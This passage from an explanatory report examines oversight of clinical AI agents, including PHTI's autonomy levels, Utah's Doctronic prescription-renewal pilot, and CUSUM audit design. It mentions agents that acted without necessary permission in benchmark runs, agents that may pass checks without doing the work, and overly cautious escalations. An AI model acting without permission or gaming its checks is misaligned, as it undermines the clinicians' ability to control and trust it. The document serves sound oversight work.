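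BABA-Bench shows why an audit also has to check how the agent reached its result. The agents achieved everything the patient needed in 921 of 1,974 runs, but in 254 of those (28%) they broke a rule, most often by acting without a necessary permission. An audit of outcomes alone would count those runs as successes. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route through each case, their pass rates rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and from 44.0% to 97.2%. A hospital that prescribes the steps of a task may therefore bring the agent within its limits much sooner than one that leaves the agent to plan them.

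### The Peterson Institute's levels of autonomy

The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates digital health products, published a report on autonomous clinical AI in February 2026. It summarizes a workshop of hospital, insurance, technology, investment and government representatives. Using blood-pressure treatment as an example, the report distinguishes four levels:

| Level | What the AI does | Evidence that PHTI describes |
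|---|---|---|
| 1: assistive | Shows trends; a clinician decides on the medication | For levels 1 and 2, randomized trials found better adherence to guidelines and modest reductions in blood pressure |
| 2: semi-autonomous | Recommends a change that a clinician must approve | As for level 1 |
| 3: supervised autonomy | Tells patients to change their dose under an approved algorithm; clinicians intervene only when a safety threshold is crossed | Limited use; pilots of autonomous coaching lowered blood pressure |
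| 4: full autonomy | Starts and adjusts prescriptions without a clinician's oversight | Hypothetical; no product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration works without oversight |

Level 2 corresponds to approval mode, and level 3 is closest to bounded autonomy. PHTI treats the trials at the first two levels as growing support for the next two. This is a weak inference, because a clinician decided on or approved every medication change in those trials, so they can't show what would have happened without a clinician's decision or approval. The coaching study that PHTI cites for level 3 had no control group and tested lifestyle advice, not prescribing.

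According to PHTI, evidence requirements should rise with automation and clinical risk. A retrospective review of whether the advice was appropriate may be enough for an assistive tool. A tool that starts treatment by itself may need prospective monitoring, in which researchers follow patients from the start of its use, with explicit "safety floors". These are minimum standards, such as a threshold for adverse events, that a hospital can tighten if more patients are harmed. The workshop's participants also wanted evidence about the whole workflow, including the people in it, and preferred clinical outcomes to process measures.

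The report gives no numbers for these requirements. One participant thought the test should be "whether a solution clears a reasonable threshold", which leaves open what is reasonable. The limits and upper bounds described above are one way to set that threshold.

PHTI proposes letting a company validate a principle once, such as safe adjustment of medication, and then update the underlying model without a full new submission. This would avoid a new trial for each release, but it conflicts with the statistical rule because the error probability may change with the model even if the principle stays the same. Continuous monitoring, which PHTI also wants, would eventually reveal a large change. A hospital would still need a new sample to know that the new version's error probability was below the limit on the first day.

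### Trials and the cost of delay

PHTI's participants disagreed about how much evidence to demand. Some thought it impractical to run a randomized trial for every model, let alone every version. They argued that AI should be compared with the care patients receive now, which may be poor or absent. Nearly half of American adults have high blood pressure, and PHTI reports that only one in four of those with the condition has it under control. If an AI system could safely treat some of the others, each year of waiting for a trial would leave them at greater risk of a stroke. PHTI also notes that others still call for trial-level evidence, and cites an article in the health publication STAT, *Why Silicon Valley Should Demand Clinical Trials for Its Medical AI* (2025).

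The main argument for trials is that other comparisons can mislead. Patients who use a new tool may be healthier or more motivated than those who don't, and results before and after its introduction may differ because an insurer changed its rules. Random assignment removes these explanations. Poor current care is a reason to expect a tool could help, but it isn't evidence that a particular tool does.

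For the fictional hospital, the argument about delay is stronger than it first appears. In the earlier month with an 8% error rate, review prevented about 16 wrong submissions. If each would have delayed a patient by eight days, review saved 128 days of waiting. But if review also delayed each of the 800 requests by one day, it added 800 days. On these invented numbers, patients with routine requests would be better off without review. A single lost request for urgent chemotherapy could reverse that conclusion, which is another reason to keep such requests in approval mode.

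The hospital could test these assumptions by randomly assigning half of the routine submissions to review and sending the other half without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong submissions from 6% to 8%, it would need about 2,550 requests in each group, which would take a little over six months to collect. Judging all 5,100 afterwards would take about 1,700 hours at 20 minutes each. That is a lot of work for one hospital, but several that use the same agent could share it. Comparing waiting times would take almost no extra work, because the software already records them. The trial would also delay fewer patients than continuing to review everything, because half of them would get the faster service from the first day.

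A trial makes the most sense before the hospital removes review from a new kind of task, particularly one where errors could injure patients. Many model versions would be replaced before a trial finished, so rerunning logged cases and doing a new audit are more realistic for updates.

PHTI's participants also disagreed about whether to begin with low-risk patients, which is safer, or high-risk patients, who may benefit most. The report favors moving quickly to high-risk patients after any initial test in a safer group. Results from low-risk patients alone can't justify that step, however many there are. After 3,000 error-free renewals for patients with stable blood pressure, a hospital would still have no cases from patients with failing kidneys and would have to start a new count for them.

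## Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah's plan for an AI system that prescribes by itself specifies a number of cases to be reviewed. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented the pilot as the first state-approved US program to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant and a telehealth service.

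A Utah law allows a state office to suspend particular rules for companies that want to test AI products. The parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

### How the system renews a prescription

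A patient creates an account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of dispensed drugs. A chatbot then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. If it finds no problem, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy; otherwise, it refers the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point. Each renewal costs $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review).

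The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. Doctronic's list of 191 permitted drugs excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but this is doubtful because the same memorandum proposes requiring a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list.

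The agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point and make the log available for review, but it doesn't specify which fields the log must contain. It also exempts the AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to create a medical record and give the patient access to it. The log could therefore be the only detailed account of why the AI renewed a prescription.

### 250 patients, or 250 renewals in each class?

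According to Fortune (2026), physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category before the AI could handle that category independently. Becker's Hospital Review gave the same account. The signed agreement sets a much lower threshold, because it counts the first 250 patients across all drugs:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
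| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The drugs on the list belong to at least nine classes, so the version reported in the press would require physicians to approve at least 2,250 renewals in advance. Under the agreement, 250 patients average little more than one per drug, so an uncommon drug could leave phase 1 without a physician having checked a renewal of it. Counting by class would reduce this problem but not remove it. For example, the class of drugs against blood clots includes both aspirin and apixaban, a prescription drug with a higher risk of serious bleeding, and 250 renewals of mostly aspirin would reveal little about apixaban.

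The agreement sets no pass value for its three phase 1 benchmarks, which are the share of requests the AI approves, its agreement with physicians, and the share of renewals that reach the pharmacy. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) requires "consistent safety" before phase 2 but doesn't define it. The 250-case threshold is therefore only a minimum amount of data, and officials have to decide whether the data are good enough.

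No published account describes a class of drug for which physicians have stopped reviewing every renewal. In early July 2026, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported that physicians still reviewed every renewal and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. The pilot was still in phase 1 after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Officials may have wanted more evidence than 250 patients could provide, or the pilot may not have reached 250 patients yet.

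### What 250 cases without a serious error would prove

By the rule of three, 250 cases without a serious error would give an upper 95% bound of 1.2%. The chance of such a result depends on the system's true rate of serious errors:

| True rate | Chance of no serious error in 250 cases | Serious errors in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 78% | 100 |
| 0.5% | 29% | 500 |
| 1% | 8% | 1,000 |
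| 2% | 0.6% | 2,000 |

Finding no errors would be strong evidence against an error rate of 2%, but it could easily happen at a rate of 0.5%. If Utah checked nine classes separately and the true error rate in each was 1%, there would be a 53% chance of finding no errors in at least one class.

The pilot's 250 patients also provide fewer than 250 independent tests. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, so if each patient made one request, physicians would have about 180 renewals to check. The upper bound would then be 1.7%, and a system with a true rate of 1% would pass 16% of the time. Some patients renew two or three drugs, which adds cases, but these aren't independent because a fact missing from a patient's history could affect all of that patient's renewals. Automation bias raises the bound further. If reviewers noticed only half of the serious errors, the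 bound would be 3.3%.

Phase 2 makes the plan considerably stronger than it would be with 250 patients alone. If physicians checked renewals for all 1,250 patients in the first two phases and found no serious errors, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors would be 0.24%, assuming one renewal per patient and reviewers who miss nothing. However, phase 2 patients may already be taking the drug when a physician reviews the decision. Many errors could still be corrected with a phone call if the review happened the same day, but the agreement sets no deadline for it.

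Accounts of this phase also differ. The Division of Professional Licensing describes a review soon after each prescription, whereas Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. With a 10% sample, physicians would check about 100 of the 1,000 patients' renewals, and the bound for the two phases together would be about 0.9%.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published a data sheet with the first results. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the AI's renewal recommendations. The AI escalated the remaining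 28% of requests, and physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate.

For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows:

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second approved | about 43 |
| Renew | Neither approved without more information | about 22 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 193 |
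| Escalate | Overly cautious | 87 |

The published accounts of the data sheet don't give the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, so readers can't judge how precise the percentages are. If the results came from 250 requests, about 5 of 180 recommended renewals would have had neither physician's approval, and the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 6%. With 2,500 requests, the range would be about 2% to 4%. The state should have the number, because the agreement requires Doctronic to report every month how many requests the AI accepted and denied.

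The 97% is also less informative than the 91%. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If a second physician had also reviewed the 655 approvals and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only 83% of the AI's recommendations. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), an economics blog post supporting the pilot, cites only the 97% and calls the results very reasonable.

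Like an override, a request for more information doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. The physician may be more cautious than a colleague, and the second physician's approval of about two-thirds of these cases suggests that this was common. In other cases, the AI should have asked for the test or escalated. To distinguish the two kinds of case, the state would need to publish whether the standard of care required the missing information and whether that information changed the decision.

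The 87 overly cautious escalations took up physicians' time but probably caused little harm. According to the state's data sheet, this caution is welcome in a new system, and officials "aren't rushing" to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. The current results can't show how safe those additional approvals would be, because the current system escalates those requests.

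### Agreement is not a patient outcome

Physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the AI failed to learn something important, the physician might not have known it either, and the case would count as agreement.

This is a realistic danger because Surescripts records which drugs a patient has received, not how the patient is doing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's memorandum lists what a full chart may add, including kidney function, blood-pressure trends, new diagnoses and notes that another physician has stopped the drug. Suppose a patient's kidneys have deteriorated without symptoms. The patient reports no problems, the AI recommends renewal and the physician agrees. All three could be wrong, and only a blood test would reveal it.

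The office considered requiring access to the chart, but in May it recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit, and record the reason if they declined. The office argued that a requirement would exclude many patients and add little safety, partly because physicians still reviewed every renewal, a reason that applies only to phase 1.

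Reviewers also disagree with each other. In undated slides for the licensing board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging, but if physicians disagree in several percent of cases, their rate of agreement with the AI is too crude to detect a 0.5% rate of serious errors.

After about three months, the pilot's public status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analyzed cases in which the AI and physicians disagreed and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". These findings are evidence against frequent, obvious harm, but weaker evidence against harm that nobody traced to a renewal. A patient who bleeds six weeks after a renewal may go to a hospital that has no contact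 with Doctronic, and the company has to report only the adverse outcomes it learns of. The agreement doesn't schedule a systematic review of clinical outcomes until phase 3, when it becomes annual.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, raised a similar objection in June. It argued that agreement rates alone don't establish safety and urged the licensing board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence is available. Doctronic's own physicians had supplied the five-month data. The state has since started an independent review.

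### The earlier figure of 99.2%

Before the pilot, Doctronic compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits and reported that the AI's treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. Utah officials said this analysis informed their decision to proceed, according to Medical Economics (2026). Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the analysis also convinced the company's founders that the system could safely renew prescriptions.

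The study is weak evidence for that conclusion. In urgent care, the AI has to work out what a new symptom means. For a renewal, it has to work out whether a drug that once suited the patient still does, which often depends on changes over months. In its own memorandum, the state makes this distinction and warns against treating the two settings as interchangeable.

The measure may also have been lenient. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of the 500 cases, so in at least 18% the plans counted as aligned even though the diagnoses differed. This can be legitimate, since different infections may need the same rest and fluids, but a matching plan doesn't prove that the AI understood the case. In the pilot, the first physician agreed with 91% of recommended renewals. That is lower than the rate of aligned plans in the 500 cases, and although the two rates measure different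 things, the 91% comes from the task that Utah wants to automate.

### The licensing board's objections and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It objected on clinical grounds that a refill is a chance to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects or interactions. It warned that without this reassessment, patients could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

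The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician still approved every renewal and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. It invited the board to review the data, and the two later formed a working group.

It was reasonable not to stop the pilot immediately, because review was continuing, but that doesn't address the board's objection to what comes later. The state's better argument is that ordinary renewals often fall short of the board's description. Physicians in busy practices may approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah allows pharmacists to dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. But neither the state nor the board has published an error rate for ordinary renewals in Utah, so it's unclear whether the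 AI is better or worse.

The pilot changed after members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs. The state's AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and having patients on apixaban and two similar drugs answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician at about day 90. The state's slides later listed one drug as removed. These changes came from clinical knowledge of individual drugs, which an overall agreement rate could not have provided.

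### Accountability and scope creep

In a commentary summarized by TechTarget, Stanford health policy and law professor Michelle Mello argued that the contract leaves Doctronic's accountability unclear if an AI error injures a patient. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, and Doctronic says its malpractice insurance covers the AI. But Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At $4 per renewal, the cap would usually be $200.

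In May, the state's AI office proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals. The state's slides list changes to the terms among the pilot's improvements. Mello points out in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have rarely had to decide who is liable for medical AI, so some uncertainty would remain even with better terms.

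Mello considers most of the permitted drugs low risk. She is more concerned about scope creep, in which a vendor makes large changes to an approved product without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss if the system proves safe. Utah has also approved another company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric drugs. In October 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covered pilots by four companies.

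As the pilots expand, officials may treat a good record with blood-pressure drugs as evidence about insulin, much as the urgent-care study was used as evidence about renewals.

### The case for access

Supporters argue that the present system also harms patients. The state's memorandum cites estimates that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medication as prescribed. A new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment, but an online service can renew an eligible prescription in minutes. Doctronic's founders, quoted on Marginal Revolution, add that computing costs keep falling while demand for care rises, so AI could relieve a shortage that training more physicians has not.

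These are good reasons to test the service, but the death toll overstates what it could achieve. Many people miss doses because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness, and faster renewals won't help all of them. After three months, the state reported that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

Much of the benefit may also be available without removing the physician. Pavelle told Fortune in January that it almost always took less than 30 minutes to get from the first message to a prescription waiting at the pharmacy. At that time, a physician was supposed to approve every renewal. If his figure included that approval, removing it would save patients less than half an hour. It would mainly save physicians' time, which could become important if the service grew too large for them to review every case. Utah could measure both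 savings by recording how long each renewal waits for approval and how many minutes the physician spends on it.

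## Monitoring an agent after review is reduced

Physicians' reviews in Utah also supply most of the data on how well the AI works. The percentages TechTarget reported for renewals and escalations exist only because physicians gave verdicts on the AI's decisions. Similarly, if the fictional hospital let its agent submit the 700 routine requests in a month like June without approval, it would lose 700 verdicts and the edits and coded reasons that come with them.

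The data that remain after review is reduced are a poor substitute for it. The escalated cases are ones the agent classed as difficult, and refusals and complaints reveal only errors that somebody else noticed. Routine requests no longer have an override rate, because nobody reviews those decisions. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes current monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. It cites a review in which only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

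### A continuing random audit

The hospital can replace the lost verdicts with an audit that continues for as long as the agent works alone. Each week, software picks some submissions at random, and qualified reviewers judge them by the same written criteria and severity classes as before. The software should also pick a few escalations so the hospital can notice if the agent starts to hand over cases unnecessarily.

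The sample has to include submissions that passed every automatic check. If the hospital audited only low-confidence submissions, it would miss the errors that the agent made confidently. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar recommendation for AI judges, which are models that grade another system's output. It recommends that clinicians review a random sample of the cases a judge didn't flag, without knowing the judge's verdict, and analyze any extra high-risk cases separately.

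An AI judge can't replace the human audit, even though it could grade all 700 submissions cheaply. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an evaluation of pediatric decision support in which AI judges, asked only for a pass or fail, passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

### Signals from one case and from many

Some problems are visible in a single case, while others appear only when staff compare many cases:

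| Signal | Example at the fictional hospital | Checked |
|---|---|---|
| Failed delivery | The portal rejects the form | On each case |
| Missing acknowledgement | No receipt after ten minutes | On each case |
| Overdue closure | No answer from the insurer after seven days | On each case |
| Error rate | More wrong submissions in the audit | Over a period |
| Override rate | Staff reject more of the high-risk requests that they still approve | Over a period |
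| Group differences | One insurer's refusals rise from 7% to 15% | Over a period |
| Shift in inputs | A new clinic sends a fifth of all requests | Over a period |

The seven days come from a federal rule, described in *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, that requires the insurers it covers to answer standard requests within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours.

In the design by Wu and colleagues, both kinds of signal can lower the agent's autonomy automatically, but only a signal from a single case can stop an action in progress. For example, if the portal rejects an attachment, the software can cancel the remaining steps and give the request to a person. A rising error rate can be detected only after the agent has finished the cases involved, so responding to it can protect only later patients.

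The hospital can sometimes check each case for a problem that would otherwise show up only in figures collected over time. Patient 4417's request failed because the hospital's copy of the insurer's criteria was out of date. A rise in that insurer's refusals would have revealed the fault after a week or more. If the software had compared the copy's version number with the insurer's current one before each submission, it would have stopped the first request.

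*Policy Cards* (2025) proposes a format for machine-readable rules, which a hospital might use to specify both checks on individual cases and measures of performance over time. Its example is an agent that sorts patients by urgency. The agent's software checks each case for missing vital signs and for confidence below 0.8. Over 30 days, it also measures whether clinicians considered at least 90% of the escalations warranted. Three events, including any diagnosis or prescription that the agent issues by itself, trigger a plan for withdrawing the change.

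A warning sign in a period's results may have a harmless explanation. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, senior clinicians and safety teams distinguish random variation from real drift at weekly or monthly reviews, and also after incidents and software updates. Unusually good results need checking too. Wu and colleagues' design raises an alarm if its checks start to approve everything when the rules haven't recently changed, because the agent may have found a way to pass them without doing the work.

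### How a cumulative-sum chart works

A monthly error rate is a poor alarm. Suppose the hospital audits 50 submissions a month and accepts a rate of up to 1% for errors of severity 3, which cause a longer delay but probably no injury. A single error raises that month's rate to 2%, so an agent with a true rate of exactly 1% would exceed the limit in about 40% of months.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence from case to case instead of starting again each month. Hospitals already use it to monitor surgeons. The hospital first chooses an acceptable error rate and a rate it wants to detect, here 1% and 3%. Each audited case then changes the score by a weight, using the formulas in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*:

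error: ln(0.03 / 0.01) ≈ +1.10

correct: ln(0.97 / 0.99) ≈ −0.02

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + weight)

An error is three times as likely when the error rate is 3% as when it is 1%, so it is strong evidence that the rate has risen. A correct case is almost equally likely at both rates, so it takes about 54 of them to offset the evidence from one error.

Suppose the hospital sets the alarm at a score of 3:

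| Audited cases | Result | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–39 | Correct | 0 |
| 40 | Error | 1.10 |
| 41–60 | Correct | 0.70 |
| 61 | Error | 1.80 |
| 62–91 | Correct | 1.20 |
| 92 | Error | 2.30 |
| 93–107 | Correct | 2.00 |
| 108 | Error | 3.10: alarm |

The floor of zero prevents earlier good performance from hiding a recent decline. Without it, the first 39 cases would have lowered the score to −0.78, and the score after the fourth error would have been 2.32.

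### Choosing the alarm level and the size of the audit

The alarm level determines how quickly the chart detects a real rise and how often it raises a false alarm. If errors are independent and the score starts at zero, the averages are:

| Alarm level | Audited cases until a false alarm, at a true rate of 1% | Audited cases until detection, at a true rate of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 2,800 | about 190 |
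| 4 | about 8,700 | about 270 |

False alarms will be rarer than this if the agent is well within its limit. At a true rate of 0.5%, an alarm level of 3 produces a false alarm about once every 29,000 cases.

Smaller rises are much harder to detect. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, applied CUSUM charts to past births at a hospital in Bristol, England, counting babies who scored below 7 out of 10 on a health check five minutes after birth. For first-time mothers, the normal rate of low scores was 0.6%, and the chart was designed to detect a rise to 0.9%. At the alarm level they chose, it would take an average of 710 births to detect that rise, and a false alarm would occur every 1,730 births on average. The charts for first-time and other mothers raised four alarms in the 2005 data. There were 27 low scores that year, about ten more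 than expected. The analysis was retrospective, so it can't show whether the alarms would have helped anyone.

With an alarm level of 3, the fictional hospital can now compare audits of different sizes. The table assumes 20 minutes of staff time per audited case. It counts only the additional severity 3 errors among 700 submissions a month when the rate rises from 1% to 3%:

| Audited cases a month | Staff time a month | Average delay before the alarm | Extra errors before the alarm | Average time between false alarms |
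|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 hours | 3.8 months | about 53 | 4.7 years |
| 100 | 33 hours | 1.9 months | about 27 | 2.4 years |
| 200 | 67 hours | 1 month | about 13 | 1.2 years |

The larger audit could take more staff time than the review it replaces. If a careful approval takes five minutes, ending this step for 700 requests saves 58 hours a month, less than the 67 hours needed to audit 200 cases. The hospital would still submit requests sooner and know more about its errors.

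*Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes spending a fixed percentage of the savings on continued checks. This keeps the agent worthwhile, but the sample of cases checked may be too small to protect patients. It would be safer for the hospital to decide the longest it can accept a problem going undetected, then calculate how many cases it must check to find one within that time. If it can't afford to check that many, it should keep reviewing every case.

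A percentage of cases is also a poor target, because detection time depends on the number of cases audited. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, suggests auditing 20% at first and lowering the share as error rates settle. For the fictional hospital, 20% would be 140 cases a month, enough to detect the rise in about six weeks. For a clinic with 70 submissions a month, it would be 14 cases, and detection would take more than a year. Small clinics that use the same version of an agent for the same task could combine their audits.

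Large faults show up much sooner. If every submission contained an error, three audited cases would trigger an alarm. The hospital would reach that number within a day at 200 cases a month and in a day or two at 50, if reviewers judged the cases immediately. The chart doesn't work for errors of severity 4, which could seriously injure a patient, because the acceptable rate is too low. One such error should be enough to end unreviewed submissions of that kind.

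### Groups and changes in the mix of cases

Separate charts for each insurer, language and hospital unit can reveal a problem that the overall chart hides. But if the 200 cases audited each month are split equally among ten insurers, each insurer's chart gets only 20 and takes more than nine months to detect the same rise. Overlapping charts also produce more false alarms. A hospital with one overall chart and three sets of group charts should expect a false alarm about every three and a half months, compared with every 14 months for the overall chart alone.

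A change in the mix of requests can cause an alarm even if the agent is as good as before. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* describes a CUSUM chart that weights each case by its expected risk. If the hospital wants to detect a tripling of the odds of an error, a correct case subtracts 0.02 from the score when the expected error rate is 1% and 0.11 when it is 6%. A month with many difficult requests therefore doesn't push the score up by itself. The adjustment depends on good estimates of risk. Sibanda and Sibanda discarded theirs because the model fitted poorly, and charted two groups of mothers separately instead.

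### Automatic return to approval mode

When the chart reaches its alarm level, the software should return the affected type of request to approval mode without waiting for a meeting. If all four errors involved one insurer, the agent could continue with the other insurers.

Several frameworks for AI agents make autonomy easier to reduce than to increase. Under *HAIF*, any team member can lower the level without formal approval, but raising it requires several work cycles without a critical error. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) lowers autonomy automatically when people have to correct too large a share of the agent's outputs. It uses a rate so that isolated errors don't make the agent switch back and forth between levels, and it requires a person to explicitly authorize every increase. *Making Agents More Consistent* has the same rule and adds that the agent never sets its own level. These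 are design proposals, so their agreement isn't evidence that the rule works in a hospital.

In a bench test by Wu and colleagues, ClinGuard's circuit breaker acted in less than a millisecond once its condition was met. This shows the software can switch levels quickly, but nobody has tested its triggers in live operation. It is unknown how often they would fire unnecessarily or whether staff could take over the work.

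After an alarm, Sibanda and Sibanda would check the data first, because a recording error may have caused it. At the fictional hospital, another reviewer confirms the four errors. Staff then look for a common cause, such as a new prompt or a changed form, and correct any similar requests that the agent has already sent.

The office manager who owns the task shouldn't restore autonomy alone, because the office benefits from less review. The clinicians and managers who set the error limits should decide, and the evidence they need depends on the cause:

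- If the reviewers misjudged the cases, the corrected verdicts are enough.
- If a connection to the portal failed, staff should repair it, send test requests and approve every case for a week or two.
- If the agent made errors of judgment, the hospital needs a new audit sample that meets the original limits.
- If nobody can find a cause, the hospital also needs a new sample, with a size fixed in advance.

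People can approve more autonomy for an agent as carelessly as they approve its individual requests. *Making Agents More Consistent* therefore records how long each authorizer takes, how often they refuse, and whether they open the evidence.

### Which evidence survives a change

Changing the agent doesn't make all the earlier data worthless. Stored requests and the reviewers' verdicts on them remain useful as test cases, but the measured error rate may no longer apply:

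| What changes | Evidence that survives | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Stored cases with verdicts; staff's own error rate | The agent's error rate, the reliability of its confidence scores and the chart's baseline |
| Prompt | The same | The same, unless the change can't affect decisions |
| Threshold for escalation | The agent's completed work, if the threshold applies only afterwards | Verdicts on cases that the agent would now submit |
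| Insurer's criteria | Verdicts on whether the agent read the chart correctly | Verdicts on whether it should have submitted the request |
| Patient population | Results for each group that the agent has already served | The overall error rate, and results for any new group |

*READY or Not* (2026) explains why a change of threshold can be easy to evaluate. In its example, an agent reviews old records to determine whether a patient's kidney function declined after a CT scan. Once the agent has finished, a separate rule accepts the answer or escalates it, so changing the rule doesn't alter the agent's work. If the fictional hospital raises its threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 under such a rule, an analyst can recalculate the error rate from existing verdicts. Lowering it to 0.85 would require new verdicts on the requests that the agent used to escalate. If the threshold is part of the prompt, the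 hospital should treat the change as a new prompt.

Replay, which runs stored requests through the new version, can justify withdrawing autonomy but not granting it. Under *Soei* (2026), a scheme for coding agents, an agent's autonomy level drops automatically if a model upgrade pushes errors in replayed tests past a limit. A good result is weaker evidence because the stored cases may not resemble future ones. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the old and new versions on cases not used in development, with assessors who don't know which version produced each output. They consider this comparison, followed by a monitored rollout, potentially sufficient for a narrow, low-risk change. A broad, high-risk change that is hard to reverse needs testing in the real workflow.

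The hospital should return to shadow mode when it has no good estimate of how often the new version is wrong, which is the case after a change of model, a major rewrite of the prompt or an extension to a new kind of patient. In approval mode, reviewers would see the new version's proposals and might accept its errors. A small edit to the prompt that changes few replayed decisions can go straight to approval mode. If the vendor still offers the old version, the hospital can keep using it while the new one drafts decisions on the same cases, so staff don't have to prepare 700 requests by hand.

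Wu and colleagues also require a new baseline for the chart whenever the workflow, the rules or the model changes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating alarm thresholds on a regular schedule as well, which would catch gradual changes that nobody recorded as a new version.

### Enough staff to take the work back

An automatic return to approval mode is useful only if someone is available to approve the requests. The fictional hospital's 700 routine submissions come to about 32 per working day. At five minutes each, staff would need nearly three hours a day to approve them. If the agent had to stop completely, staff would need more than ten hours a day to prepare them at 20 minutes each.

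A false alarm that puts the agent in approval mode for two weeks would therefore add about 27 hours of work. At 200 audited cases a month, false alarms would happen about once every 14 months if the error rate were at its limit. Raising the alarm level to 4 would reduce that to about once every three and a half years, but a real rise in the error rate would cause about five more errors before it was detected. The lower level seems better for prior authorization, though staff may stop taking alarms seriously if false ones come much more often than this.

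Monitoring also takes staff and money, and the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a nonprofit that works on the quality of care, warns that most health systems don't yet have enough of either to monitor AI comprehensively. It reports that some make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends deciding in advance who may pause and resume the agent, how staff will do the work while it is paused and how often to test the pause switch. A test may reveal that nobody covers the necessary role on nights or weekends. Staff can also lose the skill to do the work themselves. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes requiring professionals to practise important tasks regularly without AI. The fictional hospital could have each specialist prepare a few routine requests by hand every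 month.

*HAIF* would also lower autonomy immediately if a team no longer has enough people to check the AI's work. At the fictional hospital, this rule could make the shortage worse, because an office that can't spare 33 hours a month to audit 100 cases is unlikely to have the 58 hours needed to approve 700. Unless it can borrow staff from another department, it will have to send urgent requests first and let the routine ones wait.

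## Developing telemetry and governance together

A hospital's IT staff and vendors usually produce an agent's records, while managers and committees decide what the agent may do. If one group works faster than the other, the hospital may collect good data that nobody acts on, or give an agent more freedom than the data justify.

### Data without authority, and authority without data

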